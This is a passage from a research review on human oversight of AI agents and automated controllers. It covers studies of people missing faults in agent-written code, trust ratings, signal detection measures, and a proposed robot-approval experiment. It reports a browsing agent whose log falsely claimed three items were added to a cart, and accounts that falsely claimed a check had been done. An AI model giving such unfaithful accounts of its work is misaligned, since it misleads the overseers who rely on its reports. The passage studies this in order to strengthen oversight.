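Overseers can also inspect the result after an agent has finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with basic knowledge of Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the checks that came with the task. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

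When the checks failed, participants readily saw that something was wrong. When the faulty code passed, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, usually after feeling no less confident than when they missed the fault. Most had done some checking of their own:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
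| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. The largest loss was among people who checked without asking what specifically might be wrong. In five cases, they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it, a lapse like those Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

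People fixed 27.8 per cent of the hidden faults in the first half of the session and 51.4 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may account for some of this improvement. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the overall rate of 39 per cent depends as much on the chosen faults as on the people.

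A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits the account of automation bias in which every success makes the next check less likely. If the pattern holds up, an overseer who has just rejected one robot will check the next one carefully, then become less careful after seeing a single sound one.

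Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that used a web browser and kept a written log of its steps. In the first, each person worked with the agent on questions such as how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, which the pairs got wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant who was ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

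That log entry was unfaithful, and the participant could have checked it with one look at the cart. Other participants accepted wrong answers after reading about steps that sounded sensible, often explaining that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. This is some of the most direct evidence that plausible descriptions lead people to approve bad work, although it rests on what a few people said about their own decisions.

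The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the researchers built a new interface around such a list, people found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. With 12 participants, only a very large improvement would have been clear.

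### What rules and behaviour each show

The two faulty robots show what these kinds of evidence would be good for:

| What the overseer sees | Fast robot | Blind-spot robot |
|---|---|---|
| The braking rule | The fault is there to find, with the top speed and some arithmetic | No sign of the fault |
| A sample of runs | A collision, if a run includes an obstacle at top speed | A collision, if a run includes a grey pallet |
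| States the robot rates as critical | Probably a late stop for an obstacle | Probably no grey pallets |
| Old and new versions side by side | A difference, if the update changed the speed or braking | A difference, if one version detects grey pallets |
| A plan for the day's deliveries | No sign of the fault | No sign of the fault |

People watching an agent can recognise a collision without having to interpret anything. In Huang and colleagues' first experiment, as in the coding tasks, people reacted strongly to errors they could see. But finding a rare fault can take hundreds of randomly chosen examples of the agent's behaviour. A rule covers situations that nobody has recorded, but readers have to work out its consequences themselves.

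None of these experiments compared people who were given rules describing a controller with people who were shown a demonstration of the same controller. The insulin experiments compared rules with examples, but each explanation covered only one piece of advice. Yan compared written rules with case-by-case approval, but those rules were the users' own instructions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more generally that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which leaves a gap between the research and what developers do.

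In a direct comparison, whether watching or reading worked better would probably depend on the faults and the test runs. If most of the faulty controllers in a batch were like the fast robot and the test runs included obstacles at top speed, I would expect watching to work better, because the overseer would see the collision and wouldn't need to do the arithmetic to predict it.

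## What ratings of trust and understanding measure

Many studies of AI explanations ask people how much they trust a system or how well they understand it. These ratings are easy to collect and show what people think, but they don't measure whether people reject faulty controllers. An overseer can trust the fast robot, understand its braking rule, like the way the rule reads, and approve the robot even though it hits things.

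### Seven measures

| Measure | What it captures | How it could rise while oversight gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | An attitude towards the system | An editor makes the blind-spot robot's rules read more smoothly |
| Rated understanding | A feeling of having understood | A developer drops the awkward exceptions from a rule list |
| Satisfaction | Whether people like the explanation | A short summary replaces test logs that overseers found tedious |
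| Confidence | How sure people are of their verdicts | Overseers watch three successful runs and no longer see a need for tests |
| Prediction of the system's output | Whether people can work out what the controller will do | Practice with the braking rule uses up the time for checking stopping distances |
| Agreement with advice | How often people do what a system recommends | An automated reviewer recommends faulty robots, and more overseers go along with it |
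| Correct approval or rejection | How often people reach the right verdict | Overseers start approving nearly everything in a batch that is mostly sound |

Even the last measure can mislead if a study reports it as one figure, because someone who approves every controller in a mostly sound batch will usually be right. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people with and without it. By that definition, an explanation could look valuable if it persuaded overseers to approve the whole batch.

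Trust questionnaires often use blunt questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists items such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" One study asked people to rate the statement "The order of feature importance is logical", which is close to asking whether the explanation is plausible, so an unfaithful explanation could still get the highest rating.

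Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which means the two share less than 4 per cent of their variation. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. A stronger correlation wouldn't necessarily mean the explanations were better. Good explanations should raise trust in sound controllers and lower it in faulty ones, and an average over both can't show whether they did.

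Ratings of understanding and confidence are easier to assess because researchers can compare them with scores on a test that has right answers. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, with 100 people and four agents that played Ms. Pacman. One agent had learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

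Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time with videos of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9 per cent with descriptions of the rewards it expected, 28.7 per cent with a sentence stating its next action, and 22.5 per cent with heat maps. They also rated how easy the task was and how well they understood each kind of explanation. Neither rating correlated with accuracy for any of the four kinds, much as in the insulin experiment.

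More confident answers were more often right with the videos but more often wrong with the next-action sentences. Someone who had only the confidence ratings could not tell whether high confidence made an answer more or less likely to be right. Experience may not make confidence a better guide, since the formal-methods experts in the capture-the-flag study were about equally sure of their right and wrong answers.

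The agent that tried to lose a life is the closest example here to a faulty controller. People who saw its heat maps most often thought it was trying to eat dots (37 of 100 answers). With the next-action sentences, participants chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, although each was the right answer 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agents had these aims rather than the aim of dying. That preference would be worrying in an overseer, but their explanation remains a guess, because participants chose pills and ghosts, also a sensible aim, even less often than losing a life.

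In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend tests like this one over ratings. In such tests, people might predict an agent's next action, name its goal, or say what change to the situation would make it act differently. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a next action can be easy to guess and can reveal little about an agent that takes hundreds of actions. These tests all measure what people know about the controller, without having them judge whether it is good enough to release.

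The result also depends on how hard the questions are. Siu and colleagues describe a study of students in a course on the specification language Z. The students were right 89 per cent of the time about symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. A quiz on symbols alone would have greatly overstated how well prepared they were.

How often people agree with advice doesn't show whether the advice was good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that also considered whether the advice was correct. Thirteen reported overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and eight reported underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Ten used a stricter method in which people answer before they see the advice. Researchers then check whether people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and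 whether people who started out right reject wrong advice. This separates people who noticed a mistake from people who happened to agree with the system all along. The method doesn't work for an overseer who reads the rules before forming any view of the robot, because there is no first answer to compare.

### Two tasks with the same meals

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two common shortcuts. One is a proxy task, in which people predict an AI's output instead of making their own decisions with its help. The other is asking people what they think of the system.

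Both online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. In the actual task, 102 people decided whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. Most saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and smaller groups saw the recommendation alone or no AI. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide.

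Each person who got explanations saw two kinds. One showed four meals that the AI considered similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so an AI that mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon would list avocados and bacon. The researchers describe these lists as the general rules behind the AI's recommendations, but the lists contained no if-then rules, so they are only indirect evidence about rule explanations.

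| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Actual task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the actual task, 63 per cent of people preferred the ingredient lists, which they also trusted more. But they followed wrong advice more often with ingredient lists (52 per cent of the time) than with similar meals (37 per cent), in a task with only two possible answers.

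The proxy task did not reveal this, because people predicted the AI equally well with both forms. Overall accuracy on the actual task would not have revealed it either. Three-quarters of the advice was right, and weighting the figures in the table accordingly gives about 74 per cent correct with similar meals and 73 per cent with ingredient lists.

The trust ratings from the proxy task instead favored similar meals. A designer who relied on them would have picked the safer version, but only by luck, because the people who gave those ratings had performed no better with it.

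Ratings did match performance in one comparison. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also right more often (74 against 68 per cent). But the group without explanations had just 19 people. Trust differed by only about a quarter of a point between the two forms of explanation. The researchers compared averages for the two forms, which doesn't show that the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who missed its mistakes. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

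Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort when they can. People have to study an explanation to predict from it what the AI will decide, but when deciding about a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy task did find the ingredient lists more demanding.

In a follow-up that fits this account, eleven people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Overseers who are asked to think aloud in an experiment may therefore be more careful than the ones who will do the job.

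### How much of the research tests people

Many claims that people can understand an explanation are made without testing them on people. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret specifications written in it. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Three cited social science research in support, but none of the three used that research in its method.

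The same laboratory later surveyed explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those (0.7 per cent of all the papers) reported a study with people.

The true share is probably much higher, because the search missed papers that described their user studies in different terms. For heat maps alone, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested its method with users. Even at one in five, most methods go untested. Some of the 128 studies were also weak, asking people little more than whether they thought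 the method was explainable, or comparing it with an obviously worse one.

Studies that do involve people often don't measure how well those people perform. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, read 221 articles in full and dropped 83 because they didn't report task performance. The first round of checks left 67 articles. After a further search and stricter checks, 33 studies from 27 articles remained.

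In those studies, people given an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given the advice alone by only 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). This second gain was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The results were fairly consistent, and most of the variation beyond chance came from five unusual estimates out of 68.

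Haag pooled the share of correct decisions, so explanations could have a large effect on wrongful approvals even with an average gain near zero. The analysis also has no separate estimate for if-then rules, because it groups rules from Anchors with counterfactual explanations.

Studies that measure reliance directly don't agree either. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved reliance, five in which reliance got worse and six with no clear effect. The interventions included explanations and other measures, such as a second opinion. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), highlighted features, examples or both did not improve any form of reliance compared with advice alone.

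Part of the inconsistency may come from whether people get feedback on their answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. It compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95 per cent credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they got both, it did better by 0.3 standard deviations, although the credible interval for that result includes zero.

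Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so some other difference between the studies could be responsible. If feedback matters, explanations are poorly suited to approving controllers, because someone who signs off the blind-spot robot may not hear about its first failure with a grey pallet for months, if at all.

### What self-reports are good for

Counting verdicts doesn't show whether overseers will use a tool after the experiment. Reviewers who can't stand a checklist will find ways to skip it, even if it halved wrongful approvals in the laboratory, and a company would want to know that before buying it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations, but they want ratings to be used alongside measures of performance.

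Ratings can also help explain behaviour. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people with higher trust scores more often agreed with the AI and switched to its answer, and were worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers conclude that greater trust and a stronger feeling of understanding partly explain why some ways of presenting explanations increased overreliance. Counting wrong decisions would have shown the overreliance but less about its causes.

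Asking people is the right way to study an attitude. Overtrust is the belief that a system is better than it is, and the best way to detect it is to ask a question with a correct answer, such as "In how many of 1,000 encounters with a pallet will this robot fail to brake?" The experimenter can then compare the reply with the robot's record, which isn't possible with a trust rating of 4 out of 5.

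The wrongful approval rate differs from a trust rating because measuring it requires overseers to decide whether to approve each of a set of controllers that the experimenter knows to be faulty. An average trust score of 4 could come from overseers who approve everything, or from overseers who have tested every robot and have good reason to be satisfied. Rating each controller separately helps. Five-point ratings were informative for Adebayo and colleagues because they knew which of their dog-breed models was defective. But two reviewers who both give a robot a 3 may still make different decisions, with one sending it back for tests and the other approving it.

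The meals experiment suggests that ratings don't reliably rise and fall with wrongful approvals, and so can't serve even as a rough substitute for measuring them. Adding explanations raised both trust and accuracy, but changing the explanations from similar meals to ingredient lists raised trust and made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. The rise in trust alone would not have shown whether people were catching more or fewer of the AI's mistakes. More trust might also reflect a general shift towards approval (response bias), with no change in how well people tell sound controllers from faulty ones (sensitivity).

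The problem gets worse when developers use ratings to choose between explanations. They will tend to keep the wording people like and trust most, and rewording a faulty controller's rules can raise both ratings without changing the controller.

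## A study design that measures wrongful approval

None of the experiments so far had overseers approve or reject whole controllers, both with and without rule explanations, while also varying how plausible the rules sounded. An experiment with simulated warehouse robots could do this. A simulator can put each robot through tens of thousands of runs, so the experimenter would know which robots were faulty before anyone judged them.

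### Robots with known faults

The experimenter needs a clear definition of a fault. A robot might count as sound if it collides in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, and as faulty if it collides in about 1 run in 20. The experiment would exclude robots in between. A robot that collided once in 10,000 runs would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a collision, so that many clean runs are good evidence that a robot is sound.

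Each faulty robot should have a twin that is identical except that it lacks the fault. The fast robot's twin would have a top speed of 2 m/s, and the blind-spot robot's twin would detect grey pallets. Every overseer would get a data sheet with the robot's top speed, its braking rate and photographs of the warehouse that show the grey pallets.

The same faulty robot can then come with a faithful rule or an unfaithful one:

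| Robot | Faithful rule | Unfaithful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fast robot | Brake for obstacles within 2 metres | Brake for obstacles within 3 metres |
| Blind-spot robot | Brake for obstacles within 2 metres that stand out from the floor | Brake for obstacles within 2 metres |

A careful reader can find the fault from either faithful rule and the data sheet. The unfaithful rules describe robots that would be safe. Because each robot appears with both kinds of rule, the experimenter can separate the effect of faithfulness from differences between the robots. Some sound robots need unfaithful rules too, such as a rule that says a robot brakes at 2.5 metres when it actually brakes at 2 metres. Otherwise an overseer could reject every robot whose behaviour didn't match its rule, without considering whether the mismatch was dangerous.

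To vary plausibility, the experimenter can add a condition that is always true when the robot needs to brake. "If an obstacle is within 2 metres and the robot is moving, brake" sounds sensible. "If an obstacle is within 2 metres and the aisle has a number, brake" sounds odd, but it leads to the same braking in a warehouse where every aisle has a number. The robot's program can check both added conditions, so that both rules describe it accurately. Both rules also include the 2-metre figure, which a rule about infrared echoes would obscure. Before the main experiment, the experimenter should use separate groups to rate how sensible the rules sound and to test whether the odd ones are harder to use.

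*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with language models as the overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the account of how an assistant had checked the recommendation. The most elaborate account included a false statement that the assistant had verified the requirement that the recommendation broke.

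The models still caught at least 99 per cent of the errors, but more detailed accounts made some models reject more correct recommendations. In the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections rose from 58 to 96 per cent. People may react differently, and the models could always see the evidence of each error. Still, an experimenter who looked only for a rise in approvals would have missed the increase in wrongful rejections.

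### Four groups of overseers

The experimenter would assign people at random to four groups:

| | No rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| **No behaviour** | Data sheet | Data sheet and rules |
| **Behaviour** | Data sheet and a video of ten runs | Data sheet, video and rules |

Real overseers usually have some test results, so the most useful comparison is between people who see the video and people who see the same video plus the rules. The groups without a video show how rules affect approval when people have nothing to check them against. A fifth group could read an empty rule ("If the conditions for braking hold, brake") to test whether even an uninformative explanation has the same effect.

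The experimenter should pick the ten runs at random. A robot that collides in 1 run in 20 has about a 40 per cent chance of colliding at least once in ten. If the experimenter chose only runs with collisions, almost everyone would reject the faulty robots and the rules would seem to make no difference. Solomon and colleagues found that the choice of demonstration strongly affected how many harmful updates people accepted.

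In some groups, even a perfect overseer couldn't tell the blind-spot robot from its twin, because participants see only the data sheet and the 2-metre rule, which are the same for both robots. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This distinguishes losses caused by relying on an AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell the cases apart. In a related distinction, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates whether signs of a problem are available to overseers from whether overseers can detect them. If people approve the blind-spot robot after reading only an unfaithful rule, better training in reading rules wouldn't help them.

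Reading rules also takes time, which people might otherwise spend on the video. One version of the experiment should allow everyone five minutes per robot. Another should record how long people take when they work at their own pace. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the capture-the-flag follow-up showed that extra time doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

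In the self-paced version, comparing only people who took equally long would be a mistake. Rules could cause wrongful approvals by making people hurry, and this comparison would exclude that effect.

### First verdicts and second verdicts

Half of the people who get both the video and the rules could judge each robot from the video first, then read the rules and judge it again. Some studies of AI advice already compare first and final answers this way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes two measures that Schemmer and colleagues devised for this comparison. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep after wrong advice.

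The measures need adapting because a rule doesn't advise people to approve. For faulty robots, the experimenter can count how many initial approvals become rejections after people read the rules, and how many initial rejections become approvals. If 10 verdicts change in each direction, the wrongful approval rate stays the same, but the counts show that the rules affected 20 verdicts.

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice. Someone who approves a robot twice may have ignored the rule or found it reassuring. Giving a first verdict could also make people more careful, so the other half should judge each robot only once.

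### Participants and pay

The participants should be people who review automated systems for a living, such as safety engineers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so recruiting people because they often use such agents might select for the wrong kind of expertise.

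Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people trained to find edge cases, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. These professionals would make a useful extra group, because the hard part of the logic experiments was imagining how a robot could obey its rules and still lose.

Pay matters because people weigh the effort of checking against what they can gain. The experimenter might pay £2 for each correct verdict, whether approval or rejection. Half the robots should be faulty, so that someone who approves everything earns only half the maximum.

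### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Sensitivity and response bias come from signal detection theory. In the simplest version of the theory, the overseer forms an impression of how safe each robot is. Impressions of sound robots follow a bell curve, and impressions of faulty robots follow another of the same width but with a lower average. The overseer approves a robot if their impression of its safety is above a cut-off.

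Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the correct approval rate and *F* is the wrongful approval rate, then:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard bell curve lies, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A negative c means the overseer leans towards approval. Some researchers count the rejection of faulty work as the "hit", which gives the same d′ but reverses the sign of c.

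Suppose the experiment produced the following approval rates. They are invented, and so are all the other results below that have no named source.

| Invented results | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sound controllers approved (*H*) | 80% | 90% |
| Faulty controllers approved (*F*) | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.09 | 1.28 − 0.25 ≈ 1.03 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.77 |

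The rules have increased wrongful approvals by half, but sensitivity has hardly changed. Overseers have mainly become readier to approve robots of both kinds.

The remedy depends on whether the overseers have become more lenient or less sensitive, meaning less able to tell faulty robots from sound ones. If they have become too lenient, the company could set a stricter standard for approval. If their sensitivity has dropped, a stricter standard would reduce wrongful approvals only by rejecting many more sound robots, so the overseers would need better evidence.

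Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection to study how well people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied it to 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a theme, with various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Compared with people who had no AI, those who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their response criterion (c) was 0.19 lower with recommendations alone and 0.34 lower with recommendations and explanations. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the change in criterion.

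People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their c did not differ. Experienced overseers might therefore be better at spotting faulty robots but still become more lenient when they read rules. However, word puzzles are very different from warehouse robots, and each person had only ten test puzzles.

With so few verdicts, someone may approve every sound robot they see, which makes *z*(*H*) infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of approvals and one to the number of robots. Ten approvals out of ten then count as 10.5/11, or 95 per cent. A better method is to analyse everyone's verdicts together with the model:

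*z*(probability of approval) = −c + d′ × *s*

where *s* is ½ for a sound robot and −½ for a faulty one. The researchers can let both c and d′ depend on whether people saw rules, and let approvals vary between people and between robots.

### Base rates

The share of faulty controllers in a batch changes how the same overseers appear to perform. With the invented approval rates above:

| | Without rules | With rules |
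|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy if 50% are faulty | 70% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy if 10% are faulty | 78% | 85% |
| Faulty share of approved controllers if 10% are faulty | 5.3% | 6.9% |

In a batch of 100 controllers, 10 of them faulty, overseers without rules approve 72 sound controllers and 4 faulty ones. With rules, they approve 81 sound ones and 6 faulty ones. Accuracy rises by seven percentage points because sound controllers are so common that the nine extra correct approvals outnumber the two extra wrongful ones. A company that looked only at accuracy would adopt the rules and put more robots with faulty controllers into its warehouses.

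The faulty share of approved controllers comes from the formula:

*qF* / [*qF* + (1 − *q*)*H*]

where *q* is the share of all controllers that are faulty. This is the figure that matters to people working near the robots. But it depends heavily on *q*, so an experiment should report *H* and *F* and let each company put in its own *q*.

### The costs of the two errors

In the batch of 100, the rules cause 2 extra wrongful approvals and prevent 9 wrongful rejections. They are worth having if a wrongful approval does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. A wrongful rejection might mean a week of extra testing, while a wrongful approval might injure someone. Many companies would therefore do better without these rules.

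If only 1 per cent of controllers were faulty, the break-even figure would be 49.5, because the extra wrongful approvals would be rarer and the rules would prevent more rejections of sound controllers.

Signal detection theory also gives the best cut-off for an overseer with a given sensitivity. Both *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) set it at the point that produces the highest expected payoff. For approvals, this means approving a robot only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a sound robot as from a faulty one, where:

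β = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × (cost of a wrongful approval / cost of a wrongful rejection)

The corresponding response bias is c = ln(β)/d′. Suppose 10 per cent of controllers are faulty and a wrongful approval is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Then β is 1.11, and the best c for an overseer without rules is about 0.10. Such an overseer would approve 67 per cent of sound controllers and 26 per cent of faulty ones. The invented overseers have a c of −0.29, so they are too lenient even before they read any rules.

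If the two errors carry the same penalty, the best c is about −2.0, and the overseer should approve 93 per cent of the faulty controllers. A high wrongful approval rate is therefore not always a sign of bad judgement. The experimenter must tell participants the penalty for each error and pay them accordingly. One version might pay £2 for each correct verdict and deduct £10 for each wrongful approval, to test whether people who read rules still respond to the higher stakes.

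### How many people and how many robots

To detect a rise in wrongful approvals from 40 to 60 per cent, the number of independent judgements of faulty controllers needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.2² ≈ 97

This gives an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. For a rise of 10 points, from 40 to 50 per cent, the number needed is almost 390.

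Judgements are independent only if each comes from a different person. A lenient overseer approves many robots, so ten verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict from each of ten people. If each person judges *m* faulty robots and the correlation between one person's verdicts is ρ, the number of judgements needed grows to:

97 × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If each person judges ten faulty robots and the correlation is 0.2, each group needs 272 judgements, or 28 people. If each person judges twenty, each group needs 466 judgements, or 24 people. A group of fewer than 20 people would be too small however many robots each person judged. *Power Contours* likewise treats statistical power as depending on both the number of people and the number of trials each person completes.

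The study samples robots as well as participants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people's success at fixing hidden faults depended heavily on the task. If a study used only the fast robot and the blind-spot robot, its results would apply only to those two robots, even with ten thousand participants.

Researchers who ignore this can find effects that don't exist. In simulations reported in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, an analysis that ignored differences between items produced false positives between 11 and 32 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Using the same robots in every group removes only part of the problem, because rules may help with some robots and do harm with others, so the result still depends on which robots the experimenter chose.

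Suppose rules raise wrongful approvals by 20 points on average, but the effect varies between robots with a standard deviation of 30 points. If each person judges ten faulty robots from a larger pool, the approximate numbers are:

| Faulty robots in the pool | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 | 230 |
| 30 | 65 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 |

The study would need at least about 18 faulty robots, however many people took part. Building another 20 robots would probably take less effort than recruiting another 180 safety engineers per group. A reasonable pool would be 40 faulty robots, with many kinds of fault, and their 40 twins. Each person would judge ten of each, which would take 100 minutes at five minutes per robot. Separate estimates for faithful and unfaithful rules would require about 65 people per group instead of 50.

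Showing that rules leave sensitivity unchanged takes much more data. With 97 independent judgements of sound robots and 97 of faulty ones per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in d′ would extend about 0.57 either side of the estimate. An interval that wide around the invented drop from 1.09 to 1.03 would include both a large loss and a large gain in sensitivity. Narrowing it to 0.2 either side would take about 790 judgements of each kind per group. Finding no significant difference in d′ in a study such as Benk and Miller's is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

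### Results that would settle each question

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their definition of a fault, their main comparisons and their reasons for excluding participants. In the insulin experiment, excluding one person changed whether rules had a significant effect. With this design, the researchers could also compare several groups, two kinds of rule and several measures, which gives them many chances to find an effect by luck.

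The researchers also need to state in advance how large an effect would matter. For example, they might tolerate a wrongful approval rate of up to 10 per cent and a rise of up to 10 percentage points.

| Question | Yes, if | No, if |
|---|---|---|
| Do overseers miss faults when they read rules? | They clearly approve more than 10% of the faulty robots that have faithful rules | They clearly approve less than 10% |
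| Do they miss more faults than they would without rules? | Wrongful approvals are higher with video and rules than with video alone | The confidence interval excludes a rise of 10 points or more |
| Is plausibility the cause? | Wrongful approvals are higher with sensible-sounding rules than with odd ones for the same robots | The confidence interval excludes a difference of 10 points or more |

The result would be inconclusive if the interval included both zero and a rise of more than 10 points. Ruling out a 10-point rise takes nearly 400 independent judgements per group, so a small study that detects no rise would not show that there is none.

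The researchers should answer the second question separately for faithful and unfaithful rules. Rules might reduce the rate of wrongful approval from 60 to 40 per cent when people can work out the fault from them, and raise it from 40 to 60 per cent when the rules hide the fault. The average rate would then be 50 per cent with or without rules, even though the rules had a large effect in both kinds of case.

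If sensible-sounding rules increase wrongful approvals, the researchers can use d′ and c to tell whether plausibility made overseers less sensitive or only more lenient. If the odd rules and the empty rule increase wrongful approvals as much as the sensible ones do, then plausibility is not what makes the rules misleading.

### Rare faults

Half the robots in the experiment are faulty, but in real review work the share may be 1 in 100 or less. People miss things more often when they are rare, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets became rare, people shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that no target was there. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether a target was there, did not change reliably. The smaller studies reported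 larger shifts, which suggests that the true effect is somewhat smaller.

Professional searchers such as radiologists and security officers are also affected, and the analysis found no reliable difference between them and novices. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* cites false negative rates of 20 to 30 per cent in breast screening. Many of the missed cancers are visible in retrospect on the earlier image. Rarity is only one cause of these misses, since the signs can also be faint or ambiguous.

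Approving a controller is equivalent to answering that no target is there in a visual search, so an experiment in which 50 per cent of the robots are faulty probably underestimates how often people wrongly approve controllers in real work. But looking for a gun in an X-ray is a different task from working out the consequences of a braking rule, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as large for rules.

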